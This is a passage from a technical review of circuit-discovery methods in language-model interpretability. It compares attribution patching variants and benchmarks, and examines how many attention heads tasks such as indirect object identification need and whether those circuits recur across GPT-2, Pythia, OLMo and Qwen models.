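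Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG was better than plain EAP at picking out the few dozen edges that matter most, although it did not consistently reduce total error. Plain EAP's estimates can be less accurate than its results suggest. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice the true size. They suggested using EAP to narrow the search and then running ACDC on what remains.

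Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and very little of it to curvature at the patched part itself. Correcting for local curvature made the estimates worse than leaving them alone. Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor series for the whole network:

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

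where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the second term is nearly as large as the first, the original estimate is unreliable, so a researcher can screen every part cheaply and correct only the doubtful ones. One correction would not rescue the saturated example above, because both terms are zero at $a = 4$. Splitting the patch into shorter steps would, and on Llama-3.1-8B a five-step version cut the error by up to 82 percent.

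### Learning a mask

All these scores treat edges separately, which is a weakness when parts compensate for each other, as the name movers and their backups do. Mask learning adjusts all the edges together. Every edge gets a number $m_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, and the input to node $v$ becomes a mixture:

$$\sum_u \big[\, m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

Edge pruning, a method from 2024, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a mask, which has one number for each edge. Training penalizes predictions that differ from the full model's and masks that keep many edges. After training, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1 and keeps the edges marked 1.

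A learned mask can also produce a circuit where there isn't one. Conmy and colleagues tried an earlier masking method on reset networks, which lacked the trained ability, and it still improved the match to the network's output, especially with zero ablation. A control like this seems essential in a new domain, where nobody knows what the circuit should look like.

Pruning whole heads can serve as a fast first pass. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) scores heads by their weights and by how much their activations differ between clean and counterfactual prompts, then discards the low scorers and runs path patching on the rest. This method, accelerated path patching, removed 56 percent of the search space on average and cut computation by 60 to 93 percent. Pruning alone left circuits that were too large. To match path patching's performance on predicting pronouns, for example, ordinary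 pruning needed 87 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and the version that compares prompts needed 38.

### What researchers use now

ACDC and plain EAP are now mostly of historical interest or used as baselines. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It tests circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges upward, so that methods aren't rewarded for a lucky choice of size. The score is how far faithfulness strays from 1 across the whole range, so 0 is best.

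Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, opened the benchmark to competing teams. One team averaged three versions of EAP with edge pruning, which it started from EAP-IG's scores. Some of the results:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
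| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Averaged methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG performed best on average. The serious methods perform almost equally well on IOI in GPT-2 small, so that task alone is not enough to judge a method. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, perhaps because it takes so much compute that the team had to use fewer examples, or because effects measured one edge at a time don't sum to the edges' combined effect. Exact patching and the learned mask also needed too much compute for the larger models.

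Another team in the competition changed how it selected edges, rescoring them on repeated resamples of the data and dropping any whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. This brought its scores close to the best on most tasks, but not on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where it scored 0.45 and EAP-IG scored 0.14.

EAP-IG is still a common choice in 2026. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to study why models overstate their confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to decide where to edit a model's knowledge. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) uses it to find the parts of a model that distinguish living agents from inanimate causes.

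### Choices that shape the circuit

An algorithm can search for the circuit, but the researcher still has to supply a single-number measure of the behaviour, matched counterfactual inputs, an ablation method and a threshold. Each of these affects which circuit the algorithm finds.

The greater-than task shows how much the counterfactual matters. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in GPT-2 small after corrupting the last two digits of the starting year, either by replacing them with "01" or by adding random noise to their embedding. They counted a head as important if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. These are the heads that helped:

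| Measure | Digits replaced | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

Zhang and Nanda call the two sets of heads mostly disjoint, which is fair for the whole table, where only 4 of 11 heads appear in both columns. By logit difference, though, the methods agree on three of five heads. The noise results are also inconsistent, since head 6.1 helps when measured by probability but hurts when measured by logit difference. Replacing the digits identified heads that earlier work had found with more careful methods.

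The likely reason is that noise produces inputs unlike anything in training. On IOI sentences, noise made the name movers split their attention almost evenly between the two names, and restoring the S-inhibition heads did not fix this. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise wherever possible. The results also depend on which tokens are replaced. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers, while changing the two names in the opening clause revealed all three in almost every version of the test.

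The choice of measure can also hide parts of a circuit. Zhang and Nanda missed the negative name mover head 11.10 when they measured the right name's probability. The corrupted sentence had already lowered that probability to about 0.03, so a harmful head could barely lower it further, whereas the logit difference has no lower limit.

The best choice of ablation depends largely on how the researcher will later test the circuit. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, where lower is better, EAP scored 0.29 on IOI in GPT-2 small with average values and 0.03 with counterfactual values. But the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual values, which favours a search that uses them too. Conmy and colleagues found the reverse in two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, where ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and poorly with counterfactual values.

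Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that keep at least 85 percent of the model's performance, and Punzo and colleagues adopted the same threshold. Andersen and colleagues used 75 percent. Neither threshold has a deeper justification, and a lower one gives a smaller circuit.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for circuits without matched pairs. It collects gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for the directions they share, assuming that these reflect the task and the rest reflect the wording. On twelve tasks in two small models, the method did about as well as the EAP family, or better. It still needs paraphrases and a number to take gradients of, and the researchers used corrupted inputs to score the resulting circuits.

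### Why text is an easy case

English meets most of these needs with little extra work. Because text comes in discrete tokens, researchers can change one name without changing the sentence's length. Many tasks have a one-word answer and an obvious wrong alternative. Researchers can also read a single head's output as a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find one head in CodeLlama-7b that predicted the right number of closing parentheses almost every time, while the whole model was right 96 percent of the time.

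Readers of English can also guess what a sensible algorithm must do. In an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence, for example, they can see that the repeated name matters, so they know what to change.

Preparing sentence pairs for patching still takes work. Punzo and colleagues could not use an existing set of sentences in which only the final noun was animate or inanimate, because removing that noun left the two sentences identical, with nothing to patch. They built 20,000 pairs such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". After checks for plausibility and for words that every model treats as a single token, 9,532 pairs remained, and each model showed the expected preference on only 45 to 50 percent of those. Because no single noun was the right answer, they averaged the logits of more than 400 nouns of each kind, animate and inanimate.

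In another domain, researchers have to find substitutes:

| Need | In text | In a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Logit of the right word minus that of a wrong one | A right answer and a plausible wrong one, or a score for outputs with many parts |
| Matched inputs | Change a name or a date | An edit that removes what the task depends on and leaves an input the model could have met in training |
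| Ablation | The part's output on the matched sentence | The same, provided that positions in the two inputs line up |
| Threshold | A convention such as 85 percent | A cut-off fixed in advance, and random circuits of the same size for comparison |
| A check on the method | Circuits that people have worked out by hand | A model that contains a known circuit |

Proteins come closest to text, since a masked position has a one-token answer and swapping an amino acid keeps the length the same. Images are harder to edit convincingly, and cells may be the hardest case. Deleting a gene from the input is simple, but the expression levels of genes rise and fall together, so the edited list may describe a cell that could not exist. It is also hard to judge by intuition which genes a model should compare.

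These algorithms always return a ranking, even a meaningless one, so it is easy to neglect checking the method. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified, and measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others, with 1 as a perfect score. A version of EAP-IG scored 0.81. Exact patching, which measures each edge's effect without approximation, scored 0.28, lower than the 0.44 from giving edges random scores.

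## How many attention heads a task needs

Researchers can rank heads by importance without knowing how many a task needs. Wang and colleagues put 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in the IOI circuit, leaving 118 that seem irrelevant to the task. If most heads are unimportant for most tasks, someone studying a protein or cell model can also expect a short list of important heads. But researchers have used "unimportant" in several senses, and the share of heads that qualify depends heavily on which sense they measured.

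### Removing heads in bulk

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, trace the idea that some heads can be removed to two 2019 studies in machine translation. Michel, Levy and Neubig gave each head an importance score, while Voita and colleagues attached trainable random gates to the heads. Both groups could remove heads with only minor losses, and the title of Voita and colleagues' paper says that "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned". Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Head Gating* that most of the early pruning work used small custom-trained transformers or relatives of BERT.

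Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, tried the same thing on OPT-66B, a language model with 4,608 heads. They used 14 question-answering and reasoning tasks, with up to five worked examples in each prompt. Their importance score for a head was

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\, a_h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h} \right|$$

where $a_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the model's loss on the right answer. This is the attribution patching estimate with zero as the replacement value, except that taking the absolute value gives a harmful head the same score as an equally helpful one. They then removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent of heads, tested the model, removed another 10 percent, and so on.

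Average accuracy changed little until about 70 percent of the heads were removed. With one ranking of heads for all 14 tasks and five examples per prompt, removing 60 percent of the heads lowered it from 59 percent to 57 percent, and removing 70 percent lowered it to 53 percent. Only about 20 percent of the MLPs could be removed without much loss of accuracy when the prompt had no examples, and 10 percent when it did.

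So OPT-66B can still do these tasks when most of its heads are removed together. The remaining 30 percent is almost 1,400 heads, far more than anyone has explained one by one.

### Three meanings of "unimportant"

A head might be unimportant because the model does well without it while everything else is intact, because the model does well without a whole set of heads that includes it, or because the head contributes nothing in normal operation. A tiny invented model shows how these claims differ. Heads A and B can each supply the right name, and the logit difference is 3 as long as at least one is present. Head C writes almost nothing.

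| Heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A, B or C alone | 3 |
| A and C, or B and C | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |

All three heads look unimportant when a researcher removes them one at a time. But the researcher can remove at most two together without hurting performance on the task, and only head C contributes nothing in normal operation. The share of unimportant heads is therefore 100, 67 or 33 percent, depending on the definition.

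Something similar happens in real models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) studied a small model trained on short stories, some of which contain a code word that the model must later repeat. The model got the code word right 84 percent of the time. Removing any one of four heads lowered this to between 60 and 83 percent. The four separate losses add up to 37 percentage points, but removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 69 points, to 15 percent.

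Alternatively, B might write almost nothing while A is working and supply the name only when A is missing. B would then look inactive on every normal run, even though the model depends on it once A is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of self-repair between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

One study measured each layer's importance in two ways on prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For the direct effect, it converted the layer's output straight into a logit for the model's preferred next word. For the total effect, it replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because a missing layer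 can also disrupt the layers after it.

Ablating a layer lowered the preferred word's logit by less than the layer had directly added, because later layers changed their outputs. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, one later attention layer contributed much more to the preferred word after the ablation, while the others barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally push that word's logit down, pushed it down less. As an invented example, suppose a layer directly adds 4 to the logit. If removing it makes a later attention layer add 2 more and the MLPs subtract 1 less, the logit falls by only 1.

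This model was trained without dropout, which is further evidence that behaviour like that of GPT-2 small's backup name movers does not require dropout. Self-repair is usually partial, so ablating one part at a time still gives some information about what each part does. But a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that a head contributes little.

### Inactive heads and the first token

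Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested directly for heads that contribute nothing in normal operation. A head's output is close to zero if the value vectors at the positions it attends to are close to zero. The first token often has such a value vector, so a head that attends almost entirely to that token may add almost nothing to the running sum. Earlier researchers had used attention to the first token to identify "dormant" heads.

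Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could zero more than 12 percent of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. In 8 of the 14 models, the best indicator of an inactive head was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. Relying on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads.

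The set of inactive heads changed from one input to the next. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama 2 in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. So a head that is inactive on one task's prompts may be essential for another task.

Many more heads attend to the first token than are inactive. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that 43 to 78 percent of heads attend to the first token in language models of about one billion parameters. Two companion papers give somewhat different figures for the same models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports 54 percent for Pythia 1B and 78 percent for OLMo 1B. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports 58 percent for Pythia 1B, 81 percent for OLMo 1B and 76 percent for OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks.

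These percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because a head can be in the first-token class and still put most of its attention elsewhere. Xu puts a head in the class if it favours the first token over five other standard targets, such as the previous token, and gives it at least 30 times an even share of its attention. The test sequences have 256 tokens, so an even share is about 0.4 percent. A head can therefore qualify with just 12 percent of its attention on the first token, and the rest may be doing something useful.

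*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads that attend strongly to the first token, one at a time, had little effect on MMLU, especially in deeper layers. But some of these first-token heads clearly affect particular tasks. "Pattern Selectivity" tests models on prompts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them, and examines the five heads in each model that look most relevant to this task. In OLMo 1B, all five are first-token heads, and removing them together lowered accuracy by 27 points. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points for three of the heads, made almost no difference for one, and raised accuracy by 13 points for the other.

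In Pythia 1B, four of the corresponding five heads belong to the first-token class, and removing all five raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Discarding first-token heads before a search would have helped in Pythia but removed useful heads in OLMo.

### Helpful, interfering and irrelevant heads

Nam and colleagues developed a method, causal head gating, that separates heads that hurt a task from heads that make no difference to it. It resembles mask learning, but with one gate $G_h$ for each head, which scales the head's output, and they train the gates to make the right answers more likely. Training has no reason to open or close the gate of a head that makes no difference, so they add a slight push:

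$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss for answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second term uses a clipped inverse sigmoid, $\sigma^{-1}$, which increases with the gate value, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each sign, from the same starting point. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open when pushed closed, interfering if its gate stays closed when pushed open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push both times.

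They applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. In the table, a head has a role if its score for that role is at least 0.5. The last two columns give ranges across the four models.

| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating with every seed | Facilitating with at least one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63% | 26% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
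| Common sense | 65% | 27% | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 39% | 53% | 18–38% | 74–81% |

About a quarter of the heads facilitate the syntax task with any given seed, but the set usually changes from seed to seed. Only about 1 percent of heads facilitate it with every seed, while around 70 percent do so with at least one. Likewise, in the invented model with heads A and B, some fits would keep A and classify B as irrelevant, and others would do the reverse. A head is "irrelevant" if the model can do without it given the other heads kept in that fit, so it may still be active.

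More than half of the heads facilitated the mathematics task, which is also evidence against a general rule that tasks need few heads. Perhaps so many were involved because the problems require several steps of reasoning as well as reading English and writing formulas. All three tasks are much broader than IOI, so circuits may have looked small partly because researchers chose narrow tasks.

### One ablation in Qwen, 135 in Pythia

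In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one at a time, in greedy order, and counted how many it took for the model to lose 80 percent of its performance on a task. The three tasks were IOI, copying from repeated random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The fact-recall figures below cover only facts that all three models in a family knew.

| Model | Heads | IOI | Repeated tokens | Facts |
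|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | Cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention. Every head in Pythia has its own queries, keys and values, whereas heads in these Qwen models have their own queries but share keys and values in groups of six or seven. Venkatesh argues that this sharing concentrates each task in one or two heads and makes such models easier to interpret. He acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods.

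Sharing also makes the counts hard to compare. Ablating a shared set of values affects every head in the group, so one ablation in Qwen can disable six or seven heads. Six such ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 it took to stop Pythia-1.4B from copying.

A more serious problem is that the decisive heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B are in layer 0 for both IOI and factual recall. These two tasks have little in common except that both require the model to read its input, and every later layer depends on what layer 0 adds to the running sum. Removing a large part of that layer's attention might therefore make the model fail at almost any task.

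In Venkatesh's controls, removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm on IOI, and removing heads from other layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved its recall of facts. These results show that layer 0 matters more than those layers, but they don't rule out a damaged input stage, which would produce the same pattern. The controls include no other heads from layer 0 and no measure of how well the damaged models predict ordinary text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer has two sets of keys and values, so removing one set takes out half of the layer's attention.

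Results from other models show why a control from the same layer is needed. "Pattern Selectivity" reports that OLMo 1B continues sequences such as the days of the week with 80.5 percent accuracy. Removing five layer-0 heads with the expected attention pattern reduced this to zero. But removing five random layer-0 heads also lowered accuracy by 58 points on average across ten draws, so most of the drop came from losing any five heads in that layer.

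A layer-0 circuit is still possible. All four of the code-word heads in Xu's small model are in layer 0, and his controls do separate them from general damage:

| Layer-0 heads removed | Code words right | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.71 |
| The four code-word heads | 15% | 1.82 |
| Four others | 85% | 1.80 |
| All 16 | 13% | 3.96 |

Removing either set of four heads did nearly the same general harm, but only removing the code-word heads destroyed code-word retrieval. Removing the whole layer had almost the same effect on retrieval, but it also badly damaged everything else, as the last column shows. The Qwen experiments need a similar measure of general harm before anyone can say whether one ablation removed a circuit or broke the model.

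The objection about layer 0 doesn't apply to IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the decisive head is in the last layer. It also can't easily explain the results on repeated tokens, because an induction head needs information from an earlier layer. Qwen may well concentrate these tasks in fewer heads than Pythia does, though the difference is probably smaller than the difference in raw counts.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Before any ablation, the average IOI logit difference was only 0.29 to 0.55 in the Pythia models and 0.39 to 1.37 in the Qwen models, compared with 3.56 in GPT-2 small and 4.00 for Pythia 1B in "Pattern Selectivity". A small change is enough to remove 80 percent of such a small difference. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh's table gives one ablation but his text gives eight. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the shared facts but only four on the larger set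 of facts it could recall. The 135 ablations in Pythia-160M amount to 94 percent of its heads. The knowledge might be spread very widely, or the greedy order might have been a poor guide to where it is.

### What changes the count

The number of heads that must be removed to break a behaviour can be very different from the number that must be kept to preserve it. If ten heads form a chain in which each depends on the one before, removing any one breaks the task, and preserving it takes all ten. If any one of the ten is enough by itself, the task breaks only when all ten are removed, and keeping one preserves it. Venkatesh's figures are for breaking a behaviour, so they are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' figure of 26 heads, which is for preserving a behaviour.

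The difference in the number of heads is large for copying. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 small a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter. Preserving 90 percent of the logit difference required 61 heads. Xu tested a similar ability in another model with 144 heads and the same general design. Removing six of its heads cut accuracy from 16 percent to less than 1 percent, while removing a random set from the same layers left accuracy at 11 percent.

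Copying may need fewer than 61 heads. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further with a gate on every attention link between two tokens, and penalized open gates as long as the model's loss on ordinary text stayed near its original level. Only 0.22 percent of the links stayed active, but the loss rose just slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. In this sparse model, 9 heads were enough for the copying prompt. On IOI and other standard tasks in GPT-2 small and the larger OLMo-7B, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones.

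A model can therefore copy with few heads and still predict text about as well, but the original GPT-2 small may not copy that way. The extra training changed the weights and could have moved copying to different heads. The figure of 61 also depends on the search method, which chose which heads to keep by ranking their individual effects. This method can keep redundant heads and rank backup heads too low.

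The number of heads also depends on the type of ablation. A head that writes the same vector whatever the input can count as necessary with zero ablation, but not with average ablation. Draye and colleagues tried both methods and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. They did this for both the original and the sparse models, but it makes their counts low compared with those of researchers who chose one method in advance.

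The number of heads also depends on the threshold. Xu scored each head by how strongly it shows the induction attention pattern, relative to evenly spread attention. In Pythia 1B, a cutoff of 50 times gives 3 heads, 30 times gives 6 and 10 times gives 11. Removing these sets lowered copying accuracy from 4.05 percent to 0.25, 0.05 and 0 percent. In OLMo 1B, two heads above a cutoff of 100 times account for nearly the whole effect. Such comparisons need caution, though, because Pythia 1B's starting accuracy is low. When Xu removed each of eight random sets of 11 heads from the same layers of that model, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 28 percent, so some removals greatly improved copying.

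Whether a task appears to need a group of heads can depend on the measure used. In OLMoE, removing the five heads that most resemble IOI's S-inhibition heads left accuracy on IOI essentially unchanged, but reduced the logit difference, which measures how strongly the model favors the right name, from 3.95 to 0.95.

Percentages also depend on how many heads a model has, which is partly an arbitrary design choice. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, fewer than GPT-2 small, while the smaller Pythia 410M has 384. At the same cutoff of 50 times, Xu found 3 induction heads in Pythia 1B and 11 in Pythia 410M. The count is nearly four times as high in Pythia 410M, but the share is only slightly higher, at 2.9 percent compared with 2.3 percent.

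Heads might not be the best unit for judging how concentrated a behaviour is. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of all the heads together to find two directions in the running sum that matter for induction. In six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting those two directions removed 82 to 96 percent of their induction ability. Many heads could read from or write to those directions, so a behaviour can be concentrated in the running sum even when it is spread across heads.

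## Whether the same circuit appears in other text models and tasks

If name movers and S-inhibition heads appeared throughout text models, there would be more reason to look for them in a protein model. They appear in the larger GPT-2 medium, but the evidence from other model families is mixed, partly because researchers have tested those models in different ways.

### One circuit for names and colours

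In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick repeated the path patching search on GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and found every class of head that Wang and colleagues had described. The main difference was in the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium's only negative name mover, head 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the giver, so it lowers the logit of the wrong name. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

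Merullo and colleagues then tried a task with quite different wording, called Colored Objects. Each prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example at the start shows that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the three.

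Path patching revealed a procedure much like the one for names. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the "pencil" in the question has occurred before. Three other heads, 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, bring the content of the question to the final position, where it determines which colour the mover heads copy. Merullo and colleagues call these three heads content gatherers, a term from Lieberum and colleagues' 2023 study of how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. When Merullo's team stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, close to guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent.

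To measure the overlap between the two tasks, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2 percent of heads at each stage of the search, 32 in total. Of these, 25 (78 percent) were important for both tasks. Three inhibition heads and head 19.1 mattered only for names, and the three content gatherers mattered only for colours. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap. Two tasks don't always share heads, since the greater-than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 small have essentially nothing in common.

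The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of favouring the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced them, along with head 19.1, to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
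| All four | 93.7% |

GPT-2 medium could not make this repair by itself, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. Some of the gain is also unsurprising, since head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because they attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the account of the IOI circuit predicts. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore seems to work for colours as well as names. This is good evidence of reuse within one model, but weaker evidence about models in general, because GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share a design and training data.

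### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

Wang and colleagues summarized their circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences on which this algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives Mary a drink, so both names occur twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. In another version, they added two sentences about Mary, so her name occurs three times and a model that suppressed the most repeated name would answer "John".

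They measured the logit difference in GPT-2 small on 200 sentences of each kind:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model still favors "Mary", but less strongly. With two mentions, "Mary" is about eight times as likely as "John". The original circuit does better than the full model on the altered sentences, which is odd because the circuit is supposed to explain the model's behavior.

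Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to ablate every path outside the circuit. The circuit of Wang and colleagues includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", because an ordinary IOI sentence repeats no other name. The ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated and leaves only the signal for "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the ablated model it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking. It is a by-product of the test and isn't part of how the full model solves the task.

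The full model succeeds partly because two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even when "Mary" is repeated too. Name order also matters. With two mentions of Mary, the logit difference averaged 2.83 when her name came first and 1.20 when John's did. Previous-token head 2.2 may contribute, since it responds more strongly to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues leave a full account of how the model chooses between two repeated names to later work.

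They searched for circuits on the new sentences and found no new heads. They only had to restore the connections that carry the repetition of "Mary", which added 10 connections to the original 110 for sentences with two mentions and 20 for sentences with three. The extended circuits kept 77 and 78 percent of the model's logit difference, respectively. The heads overlap completely partly because the search started from the original circuit and added to it. But they also searched the whole model with path patching and found no other head with a substantial effect.

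So the same heads handle the altered sentences, but the algorithm attributed to them fails. A forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, reports a similar result from a small test. It compares 128 pairs of sentences in which John and Mary go to either "Mary Park" or somewhere like "Cedar Park". The duplicate-token heads responded strongly to the extra "Mary", but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", and the logit difference fell by only 0.23. When Wang and colleagues added a whole sentence about Mary, the logit difference fell by 2.3, and the S-inhibition heads also attended to her second mention.

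Perhaps these heads respond to a repeated name when it is the subject of a clause, but mostly not when it is part of a place name. The post does not include the patching needed to test this. Either way, "remove whatever is repeated" is too simple a description of what GPT-2 small does, and a researcher who looked for that rule in a protein model might miss a circuit that works like GPT-2 small's.

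### Three models of similar size

Researchers have used the same role names outside the GPT-2 family. Haklay and colleagues list heads that an earlier study identified in Pythia-160M, including four name movers, some S-inhibition heads and a previous-token head. Other heads in Pythia-160M lower the logit of the wrong name, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Heads with the same number can have different roles in different models. For example, head 10.7 copies the right name in Pythia-160M but suppresses it in GPT-2 small.

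The main evidence against a common circuit comes from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, in which Xu compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on each of four tasks: IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in. According to Xu, the Chinchilla study had already found that different models use different individual heads for the same task. Xu argues that the type of head differs too.

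For each combination, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages over the test prompts. For most of the groups selected for a specific task, Xu also removed ten random sets of heads, each the same size as the group and from the same layers. On IOI, the name-mover candidates were the five heads that most favoured the recipient's name over the giver's at the final position. The S-inhibition candidates attended at least twice as much to the giver's name as to the recipient's.

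The table gives the change in IOI accuracy in percentage points, with the average for the random sets in brackets where Xu reports it:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

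All three models score the right name above the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but Pythia depends most on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition candidates and OLMoE on name-mover candidates. OLMoE's starting accuracy is low because it scores some other word, such as a function word, above both names on about 41 percent of prompts.

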